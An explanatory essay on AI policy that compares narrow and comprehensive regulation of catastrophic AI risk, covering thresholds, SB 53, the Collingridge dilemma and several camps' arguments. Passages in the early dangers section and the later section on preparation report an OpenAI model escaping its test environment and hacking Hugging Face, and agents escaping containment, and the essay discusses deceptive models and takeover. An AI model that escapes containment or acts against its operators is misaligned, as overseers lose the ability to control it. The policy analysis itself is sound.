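# Targeted measures and comprehensive regulation for catastrophic AI risk

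## What is being compared

Governments worried about catastrophes involving advanced AI have options ranging from making AI companies publish their safety plans to banning the most powerful systems. Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, summarise documents and answer questions about virology for any user. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, drafters set a threshold, a measurable line above which a rule applies. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed one to the US Congress. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposed rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A rule can also omit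 the count of operations and depend only on features of the developer, such as its spending, which lawyers call entity-based regulation.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or enormous economic damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier developers, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Many people in this debate fear events thousands of times worse than that minimum.

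### The dangers, and why a market may not deal with them

Three dangers come up repeatedly. The first is biological attack, since a model might help people without expert training make a pathogen. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* cites a 2024 finding by the UK's AI Safety Institute that several models answered science questions about as well as people with doctorates. The second is cyberattack. AI tools speed up an attacker's work, from surveying a target to writing the code that exploits its flaws, and so reduce the time, money and skill an attack needs, according to *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), a briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop or reverse. The Office of Rep. Lieu,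 a California congressman, points to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

In an ordinary market, a company whose product hurts its customers loses business. The victims of an engineered epidemic would mostly be strangers who never bought anything. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Courts can make the company pay for some of it, but the company cannot pay more than it owns.

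Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers by one in a thousand the chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. On average it saves society $1 billion, far more than it costs. But a company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion in the accident, so the precaution saves it only $20 million on average, and the company does better financially to skip it. The precaution would make financial sense only for a company that was worth more than $50 billion and expected a court to make it pay in full.

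Competition adds to the problem. *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a race to the bottom in which developers cut corners on safety work that brings them no advantage over rivals. Companies still do some safety work, since they have reputations to protect and business customers who care about security. Anthropic also reports that its safety research has had unexpected benefits for AI science in general. The economic argument predicts that companies will do too little, but it does not by itself show which rule would make up the shortfall.

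### Scope and force

Public argument often reduces that choice to whether AI should be "unregulated" or "heavily regulated". Michael Frank's 2023 CSIS piece, *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, called "doing everything" and "doing nothing" a false choice, and legislation since then supports his view. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by LawAI's count. The press calls both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 landmark AI laws, although Colorado's addresses discrimination by automated decision systems and California's addresses catastrophic risk.

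Such laws differ mainly in scope and force. Scope is how much of AI a rule covers. Force is how strongly the rule binds those it covers, and it rises in steps: a duty to disclose, a duty to meet standards, a duty to get approval, and an outright prohibition. The two vary independently, and there are real examples of every combination. Several of the examples with strong force come from bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared in the first week of December. The ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, as described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The European entries draw on *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025).

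| Force | Narrow scope: frontier models or their developers | Broad scope: AI across many products and uses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53: large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | California's AI Transparency Act: developers of generative AI provide watermarks and records of origin |
| Standards | SAFE AI Act (US discussion draft): frontier models must meet government safety standards | Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024: developers of high-risk systems take reasonable care against discrimination |
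| Approval | MONITOR Act (US bill): no release of an advanced model without approval | EU AI Act, high-risk systems: a conformity assessment before sale or use |
| Prohibition | Sanders bill (US): a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence | EU AI Act, banned practices: no social scoring, whatever system does it |

Some of these entries fit their cells loosely. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and the Sanders bill would set up a Cabinet department to police the whole industry. A European conformity assessment is weaker than a licence because the providers of many high-risk systems carry it out themselves. The bottom right-hand cell contains a ban on certain practices because no government has tried to ban AI itself. In the narrow column, only SB 53 is law.

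The most important contrast is between regulation that is narrow in scope but strong in force and regulation that is broad but light, a difference that is lost when both are called "heavy regulation". Licensing a handful of frontier models is narrow and strong. Almost every business that uses or makes AI would never deal with the regulator, while a few companies could not release their main product without permission. The EU AI Act is broad in scope and light for most systems. Fry describes its tiers: a short list of banned practices, a longer list of high-risk uses such as hiring and border control, some transparency duties for "limited" risk, and no requirements for "minimal" risk.

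"Targeted" and "comprehensive" suffer from the same trouble. A targeted measure is a rule or programme aimed at one danger, one step towards harm or a few actors, which leaves most AI development and use alone. A comprehensive regime is a body of rules that either covers AI broadly or controls whether anyone may build or release a frontier model. Those are two different kinds of comprehensiveness, and a law can have one without the other. CSIS called the EU's draft comprehensive in the sense of breadth and saw that as its main weakness, because sorting AI uses by risk across every sector would do little about catastrophes. (The final law added duties for makers of general-purpose models.)

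Politicians and companies like the word "targeted" and apply it broadly. In 2024 Anthropic used it for rules on the most powerful models that would be as "surgical" as possible, with no burdens unrelated to catastrophe. In a statement, the office of Rep. Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, quoted another congressman calling the bill targeted and stressed that it covers only developers with very large research budgets. Yet Hashim and colleagues list a later version of the bill among three that would let the government block dangerous models. That version is targeted in scope but comprehensive in its control over release, so the label alone can mislead readers about how forceful the bill is.

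### Timing and the point of intervention

Rules also differ in when they act. Licences and compulsory tests come before any harm, while incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Liability works at both points, since courts compensate victims afterwards and the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful beforehand. LawAI argues that prevention is worth more where harm is fast or irreversible, as it would be in most of the catastrophes at issue. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, they may well restrict the wrong things. Waiting lets them learn from real cases, but people are harmed in those cases. Developers and their customers pay for prevention, whereas victims suffer the first losses under a system that waits.

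The last choice is where to intervene. A government can act at any point in the long chain of actors between a chip factory and a person harmed by AI.

- Chips and data centres. Export controls limit who may buy advanced chips, and cloud companies can check who is renting computing power. Few companies are involved: Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the most advanced lithography machines.
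- The developer. A law can require a safety framework, protect employees who report wrongdoing, or demand security against theft of the model.
- The model. Testers can examine it for dangerous abilities before release.
- Access. A company that offers a model can verify its customers and refuse some of them. This fails for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer can no longer withdraw it.
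- Use. The law can punish the person who misuses a model, or forbid one application, as Illinois did with AI therapy chatbots. It can also watch the suppliers an attacker needs, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for.
- The target. Software firms can patch flaws before attackers find them, and better ventilation and faster vaccines would blunt an epidemic whatever its origin.

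Measures near the start of the chain are easier to enforce but blunter. Chip controls, for example, affect medical research and weapons work alike. Measures near the end can be precise, but someone has to monitor an enormous number of individual uses and judge each in context, since detailed help with virology may go to a vaccine laboratory or to a terrorist. LawAI recommends strengthening defences where possible, because restricting dangerous capabilities is hard and tends to concentrate power in whoever enforces the restriction. It acknowledges that some weapons, such as nuclear weapons, have no good defence. Anthropic reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same chain. It argued that listing and regulating uses one by one is hopeless because a chatbot sold to the public can do almost anything, whereas the underlying model needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips and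 is the easiest thing to track. The two arguments conflict only in part. Ease of tracking is a reason to regulate the model, but it remains open whether doing so would stop an attack more cheaply than strengthening defences would.

### Two senses of "marginal"

Supporters of modest policy often say they want to act "at the margin". The phrase can mean a small change to existing policy, such as one more reporting duty. It can also mean the difference a measure makes compared with what would have happened anyway, which is how economists use it. The size of a policy change does not determine how much difference it makes.

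When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill's requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. Such a law therefore changes little in those companies' conduct when it first takes effect. But Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* points out that companies can stop voluntary disclosures at any time, and that a legal duty would prevent this as models grow more powerful. The difference the law makes depends on how companies would have behaved later without it, which nobody can observe.

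The MONITOR Act is a harder case. It is a very large step from existing statutes but may be a smaller one from current practice. The Trump administration already runs what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, and Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write that system into law. It is hard to say how much smaller the step is because, when Conner wrote in October, the administration had not published its framework and it was unclear which models it covered.

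Marginal risk is the risk an AI model adds beyond a baseline of what people could already do without it, using search engines, textbooks and older software. In 2024, Anthropic judged that the marginal risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was still relatively small but growing rapidly. The baseline also changes over time. Once an open-weight model with a dangerous ability is available, keeping a similar model off the market prevents much less harm than it would have before that release.

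### The Collingridge dilemma

An older disagreement about when to act underlies the disagreements about force. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, argued that a new technology's effects are hardest to foresee when the technology is easiest to change. Early on, a government could redirect it easily but does not know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

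Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies the dilemma to AI in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could easily have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real danger, so Anthropic backed disclosure laws, which would produce evidence and keep other options open. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the risks had arrived, citing the hacking ability of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, and wanted binding rules.

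Two features of AI make this dilemma harder than usual. First, legislation can take several years, and Amodei argues that AI may go from an amusing toy to a system of enormous power in that time. The period when regulators know enough to act and can still change the outcome could therefore be very short. Second, releasing an open-weight model is close to irreversible on the day it happens, without decades of entrenchment. These features don't settle whether to regulate now, but gathering evidence first works only if there is still time to use the evidence once it comes in.

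### Five positions

People who take catastrophic AI risk seriously fall into roughly five camps, though many combine measures from more than one, and some, such as Amodei, have moved from one camp to another.

Supporters of narrow measures would block particular routes to harm, through steps like DNA screening and better software security, and otherwise leave AI development alone. Those who put disclosure and government capacity first want developers to publish safety plans and report incidents while governments build the expertise to judge what else they need. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds this disclosure model in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Advocates of liability, insurance and private auditing would make developers liable for the damage they cause. They would rely on insurers and independent verification organisations, private bodies that government licenses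 to check AI developers or models, to press for safer practice. Supporters of approval before release compare frontier models to aircraft and want a public authority to be able to keep an unsafe one off the market. The last camp would slow or halt development itself. One way is to deliberately pace the growth of AI capabilities, and more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government to help develop the tools for this, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries agree to stop dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications.

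## The case for narrow measures

People who favour narrow measures often take catastrophic risk as seriously as anyone else in the debate, but they disagree about what rules should target. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Kristian Stout (2026) argues that in most of the scenarios people worry about, the risk comes from particular capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, and from the conditions under which someone can reach and use them, rather than from the existence of a model. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may want the same capability from the same model. Stout also argues that officials who treat "AI" as a single object can use a danger from one part of it to justify supervising all of it.

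Stout would have companies watch for unusual patterns of use and identify high-risk customers. He thinks know-your-customer checks, like those banks carry out, are worth considering for access to the most sensitive capabilities. The law would define specific forms of misuse and otherwise leave firms alone.

His distinction between existence and access holds up well for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it is much weaker for an open-weight model, which gives every user every capability at once. It also assumes that the danger comes from a person misusing the model. Identity checks on customers would not stop a system that acts against its own operators. Even where the distinction holds, it shows only that narrow measures can address the danger. The case that governments should stop at those measures depends on four more arguments, which readers can accept or reject separately.

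### Regulators do not know enough

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. But in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, he opposed ambitious rules because nobody yet understood what form the technology would take. One of his examples was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills on the job. Developers might achieve it by letting a model process perhaps 50 million tokens (fragments of words) at once. The model's parameters would stay fixed, and the governance problem would change little. Or they might enable a model to update its own parameters as it works, in which case the system would change after its pre-release safety test. A law written for one design could be badly wrong for the other.

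Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that generality causes a related problem. A program that screens job applicants has one purpose, and a regulator can test it for discrimination. A general-purpose model writes children's stories, legal drafts and computer code, which raise different concerns. These uses have little in common except technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Those features are easy to measure but predict harm poorly, so a compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot that took little computing power to train and catch a climate model that took a lot.

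Companies can also design around a technical rule. When EU law imposed special requirements on crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The rule did not cover the new crops, which may carry equal or greater risks.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, a powerful technology whose effects arrived over decades as people reorganised their work around it. They consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. Drastic restrictions might make sense if superintelligence were about to escape control, but could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, so they look for policies that help in either case.

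### Early guesses become permanent

Ignorance would matter less if legislatures corrected their mistakes quickly, but Ball doubts that they do. He told 80,000 Hours that regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones. His example is open-source AI. If many people can build on freely available models, a single company is less likely to gain overwhelming power, so a rule that made open release impractical might cause the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. Ball concedes that open models may turn out to be terrible, but he thinks government should not settle the question before anyone knows the answer. An essay in Lawfare adds that legislators may call an AI law an experiment and then leave it in place permanently.

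The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has turned this caution into political advice. In November 2026, its analyst Juan Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any heavy-handed bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He saw an opening for a light-touch law that deals with core concerns without sacrificing innovation. In the Washington Examiner, he explained that a light touch means avoiding rigid rules before people fully understand the technology's benefits, rather than doing nothing.

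A month before his advice to Congress, Londono (2026) set one condition for a federal framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He argued that it must preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. That condition is in tension with the worry about permanence, because if Congress guesses wrong, there will be no differing state laws left to compare with the federal one.

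Ball allows exceptions to his scepticism. He approves of governments setting new encryption standards before there are quantum computers that would break today's encryption, because the threat is specific and the remedy is technical. He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in roughly the same class, though their remedies are less well defined. He also supports transparency duties, whistleblower protection and know-your-customer (KYC) checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power, since these would be useful in almost any future.

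He has also changed his view of timing in response to evidence. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed, but supported the lighter SB 53 a year later, partly because OpenAI's o1 model had convinced him that capabilities were about to rise fast.

### Officials and interest groups can misuse oversight

Ball expects teachers' unions, actors and therapists to press any central AI regulator, even one created to prevent pandemics, to protect their occupations when AI threatens their jobs. He told 80,000 Hours that laws in Nevada and Illinois against AI therapy were plain interest-group politics. They may have been, but legislators may also have wanted to protect patients, and neither state needed a frontier AI regulator to pass its law.

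In mid-2026, as he prepared to join OpenAI, Ball also warned against officials monopolising frontier AI. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he was alarmed by a voluntary federal pre-release testing programme that intelligence agencies would largely run under classified rules. Agencies could test models the public had never heard of against standards nobody could disclose. He also complained that officials had imposed global export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. These are good reasons to distrust discretionary power but weaker reasons to oppose legislation, because officials did all this without a licensing statute, and a law with published standards and a right of appeal might have restrained them.

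Stout applies the same suspicion to independent verification organisations, which Ball has helped to design. Verifiers would need licences, access to companies' private systems and the authority to suspend certificates. Stout thinks this would reorganise state oversight around new intermediaries instead of replacing it. The verifiers would also depend on fees from the companies they assess, as credit-rating agencies do.

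### Defences have to spread

Software that helps an intruder find a flaw in a system can also help the system's owner find it. Stout therefore expects security to depend on defensive AI spreading across firms and eventually to individuals, and he worries that a small set of licensed evaluators would slow that spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fuller argument. They contrast resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb and limit harm, with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a capability. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls. It is also brittle, because if everyone's safety depends on a few companies keeping a capability to themselves, one leak exposes everyone. Their favourite example is phishing. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a fraudster, while email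 filters and web browsers have more context. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen those defences and also pay for better software security, incident reporting and technical expertise in government.

Defenders need time for any of this. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure. Giving some companies early access was itself a narrow measure, but it was possible only because one developer held the model and could choose who got it first. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect future risks to be harder to handle case by case.

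### Koonin's three obstacles

In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Steven Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring or medicine. He gives three reasons for doubting that they can control the development of frontier models.

- Verification. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and test the air. A data centre that is training a dangerous model looks much like one that is forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.
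- Self-interest. Governments keep agreements while they are cheap. Giving up AI would cost them military power as well as income.
- Benefits. Nuclear restraint asked most countries to forgo only a weapon. Restraint on AI would also mean forgoing better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields, so doctors and farmers would oppose it.

Koonin wants developers to keep detailed records of tests and incidents for a government body to inspect. He also wants to harden infrastructure, fund research into how models work internally, and keep American and allied developers in the lead. Internationally, he favours narrow agreements modelled on the screening of DNA orders. He chose that model because dangerous sequences have few legitimate uses and buyers have to go through a supplier. He would seek similar agreements on AI designed to optimise biological or chemical agents.

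All three obstacles are stronger objections to a worldwide halt than to domestic rules. Koonin replies that a developer could escape strict supervision by relocating or by releasing its model openly. But his remark that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory is far more applicable to small models than to frontier models, whose chips come from a handful of firms. His own agenda is also stricter than it first appears, since he sees merit in letting domestic supervisors require mitigations. He admits that AI may weaken his template by designing dangerous sequences that no screening database contains.

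### Measuring marginal risk

A government that wants to act only where AI adds danger has to measure the addition. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), when the argument was mostly about open-weight models. An analyst picks one kind of misuse and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would attack, and how.
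2. Establish the existing risk, without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One example Kapoor and his co-authors considered was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had "fuzzing" programs, which feed software random inputs until it crashes, and defenders ran the same programs and patched what they found. Kapoor and his co-authors saw little evidence that open models added much to what attackers could already do, and defenders could use the models too, so they judged the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake intimate images of real people. They also found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps. Some warnings about biological weapons, for instance, were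 made without comparing a chatbot's advice with what the same person could find online.

The judgement on software flaws is now out of date. Mythos is not an open-weight model, but after the warnings about it nobody could reach the same conclusion at the fourth step as Kapoor and his co-authors did in 2024. The reasoning has lasted, though, and companies have adopted it. Under its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI considers whether a capability would create a "net new" risk, and it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

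Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to regulation. They trace a "risk chain" for a biological attack, which runs from malicious intention to an idea, a genome sequence, a live organism and its release. Regulators would ask what makes each step difficult, which existing rules rely on that difficulty, and whether AI removes it. A model can shorten years of study, but an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory, so controls on both probably remain largely effective.

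The main dispute concerns the moving baseline. If ten successive models each raise the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the one before, the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor would see ten small increases and permit them all. The fourth step is also a problem, because when a harm has never happened, a lack of evidence may mean only that nobody has run the right experiment. The method also helps little with loss of control, since web searches and textbooks provide no baseline for a system that escapes by itself.

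### When a rule may single out AI

Wang and colleagues prefer technology-neutral law, which governs an activity or a harm whatever tool people use. They would accept rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort, when three conditions all hold:

1. Technology-neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the existence and configuration of the technology.
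3. The benefits of the technology-specific rule outweigh its potential harms.

There is a good case that catastrophic AI risk meets the first condition. Nuclear safety law strictly controls particular materials and facilities because nobody can undo a meltdown. Although Wang and colleagues generally think models are poor targets for regulation, they concede that the same reasoning can justify acting on AI before a disaster happens.

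The second condition is harder to apply. Their clearest example is fake intimate imagery, a common and well-documented harm that filters in image generators might prevent. For catastrophes, they want the risk to be evidence-based, yet they acknowledge that assigning a precise probability is nearly impossible with little or no historical data. A regulator who demanded strong evidence would rule out many of the cases that meet the first condition. Which cases qualify therefore depends heavily on what counts as "plausible", a word most people in this debate would apply to an AI-assisted biological attack and far fewer to loss of control.

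### Karnofsky's playbook

Some people who fear that AI could take over also favour partial measures because each could lower the risk, rather than because they distrust regulators. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes a plan from a playbook. A plan suits a project that fails unless several things all go right, such as starting a company. A playbook is a set of moves that each improve the odds. He thinks a playbook suits AI because there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if efforts to prevent it grow no further.

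Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each of four measures independently removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together they lower the chance to about 13%, and each is worth having even if the other three fail. If survival instead required four independent successes, each with a 50% chance, the chance of surviving would be 1 in 16, and progress on a single one would barely change it.

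| Measure | Some success | Great success | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research (making AI do what its supervisors intend) | Better training methods, or one convincing demonstration of a deceptive model | A cheap method that works far beyond human ability | AI may outgrow its supervisors too quickly |
| Standards and monitoring | Leading companies adopt an imperfect voluntary standard | Governments turn it into law and enforce it abroad | Companies may game it, or careful ones may fall behind |
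| A successful, careful AI company | It funds safety work and sets practices that others copy | It spends a lead of several months on automated safety research | Outsiders cannot be sure its leaders will stay careful |
| Information security | Stealing a powerful model becomes difficult and unreliable | Possibly, secure containment of a misaligned model | Some people think protection is hopeless |

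Karnofsky, who discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president, calls helping AI companies the trickiest of the four measures. The measures are also less independent than they are taken to be in the arithmetic, because a standard that slowed only careful companies would make them lose the lead that the third measure depends on.

Stout would have policy stop at narrow measures. Karnofsky would go further. In his best outcome for standards, the US government enforces them on other countries, with tools that range from sanctions to cyberwarfare. His playbook also depends on how likely one thinks disaster is by default, because people who think it nearly certain will want something closer to a plan.

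### Rare and irreversible harm

Fraud happens often enough for regulators to learn from it, and courts can order compensation for some of the loss. A catastrophe may happen only once, so the four arguments against general rules do not all apply to it equally well.

Lack of knowledge remains a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it is a much weaker reason to wait for cases, because the first case may be the catastrophe. Ball accepts much of this. He mocked the idea that liability would be enough, saying he looked forward to suing al-Qaeda after a pandemic. He also told his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that government is best placed to deal with tail risks, which are very unlikely but very severe, because markets and insurance may not handle them efficiently.

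The argument about permanence also weakens, because a legislature can repeal a bad law, however slowly, but deaths are irreversible. The argument still holds against a regime that lets a few bodies decide who may build AI, since the resulting concentration of power could be hard to reverse. This is a serious objection to some licensing schemes, but it does not apply to DNA screening. The danger of capture and abuse does not depend on the kind of harm, and if anything it grows with the stakes, because frightened voters and legislators may grant wider powers.

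The argument for spreading defences depends most on the type of attack. Ball told Wiblin that government officials assume no complete solution exists and rely on a series of "95% solutions". Three independent layers that each stop 95% of attempts would let through 1 in 8,000. That would be very good protection against fraud, but 1,000 serious attempts to engineer an epidemic would still carry about a 12% chance of at least one success. The layers may also not be independent, since the same model might help an attacker evade DNA screening and design a pathogen that existing vaccines don't protect against. Reducing the attempts from 1,000 to 10 would cut the 12% chance to about 0.1%. Limits on access to the most dangerous capabilities could do this, and they count as narrow measures in Stout's sense. But if anyone can download the model, somebody has to impose those limits before its release.

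## The case for disclosure and government capacity first

Officials cannot limit access to a dangerous model before its release unless they can recognise that it is dangerous. Most of the people with that skill work for the companies that build frontier models. The second camp therefore wants governments to start by learning, and to restrict little until the dangers are clearer.

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI defend this view in full. The title refers to financial options, which give their holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something later. Winter and Bullock likewise want governments to acquire the ability to regulate AI well without yet using it much.

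### Radical optionality

The argument starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should manage them.
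3. A technology with that much civilian and military power will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock leave the first assumption for others to defend. For the third, they rely on a comparison with nuclear technology. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, even though libertarians may be right that governments overregulated nuclear power stations.

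The second assumption, taken alone, would favour waiting. Winter and Bullock share Ball's worry that early rules are hard to undo. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. The fourth assumption is a reason to prepare while waiting, because a government that begins hiring only when the danger is obvious may be too late for a measured response. A testing laboratory, unlike a detailed rule, is useful however the technology develops.

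Their main proposals are these:

- Information. Developers would publish what is safe to publish and send more sensitive material, such as test results, to a federal office in confidence. Auditors would later check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it.
- Whistleblowers. Federal law would protect employees who warn a designated agency about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Releasing a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, without any warning, would probably have been legal.
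- Testing. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, a basis in statute and more money.
- Security. The government would write detailed voluntary standards for protecting models from theft, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts.
- Staff. Agencies would hire more experts than they need today and could keep a reserve corps of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times CAISI's funding.
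- Adaptable rules. Some rules would take effect only after a specified event, an arrangement called an if-then commitment. Agencies, which can act faster than legislatures, would define "frontier model".

Winter and Bullock also oppose preempting state laws before there is a federal rule to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023), the ban would have been hard to repeal, and a federal replacement would probably have taken a long time.

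### Who pays for preparation

The word "radical" refers to the amount of money, effort and political capital that Winter and Bullock think governments should spend on being prepared, which is almost unlimited. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth many times what governments put into it, because so much depends on how the transition to transformative AI goes.

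That depends on how much the measure achieves if it works. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of success, and success lowers the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. On average the programme prevents $50 billion of damage. If success lowered the probability by only one in a million, the average benefit would be $5 million and the programme would be a waste. High stakes justify a large budget only for programmes that could noticeably reduce the risk.

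Winter and Bullock say that taxpayers would bear almost all of the cost and that the burden on AI companies and innovation would be negligible. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required about five companies to email the department their safety test results and details of their security every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

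The example supports the claim about reporting, which is the least burdensome measure on the list. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are more burdensome, and that broad whistleblower laws might help employees leave with trade secrets. Better-informed officials will also sometimes restrict a model, which costs its developer money, though Winter and Bullock treat this indirect cost as a benefit.

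### When to use the option

Libertarians worry that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise officials will never abuse new authority. But most of the proposed measures let officials gather information, not forbid anything. Bullock also expects companies to benefit from a competent agency if the public suddenly demands regulation, because such an agency could respond with narrower rules.

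The essay's main safeguard is oversight of the agencies by Congress and the White House, which would help against an overzealous agency but not an overzealous president. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build a politically independent expert staff. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of overreach. They cite the government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

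A harder problem is deciding when preparation should end. The government is supposed to regulate once the need is clear, but people who disagree about the current evidence may also disagree about later evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, as LawAI (2026) recounts. Amodei had decided by then that disclosure was no longer enough. If-then commitments could reduce this problem, because although legislators would still have to choose a trigger, they would agree on it before they knew which company it would affect.

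### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first tried a more forceful approach with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment limited it to those that also cost at least $100 million in computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the bill's two main parts in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages if a breach caused one.

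Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He considered it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology industry association. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

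Newsom asked a group of academic experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Developers, who have most of the technical knowledge, would decide how to manage the risks and would disclose their evidence, and others would check their claims. The experts favoured whistleblower protection, independent assessment and a system for reporting incidents.

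In July, Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, around transparency and whistleblower protection. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the change as part of a wider shift in state bills from liability towards disclosure. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators later limited the duty to publish a safety framework to large developers, and exempted risks posed by information that is already public in much the same form. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department would recommend changes to the legislature each year.

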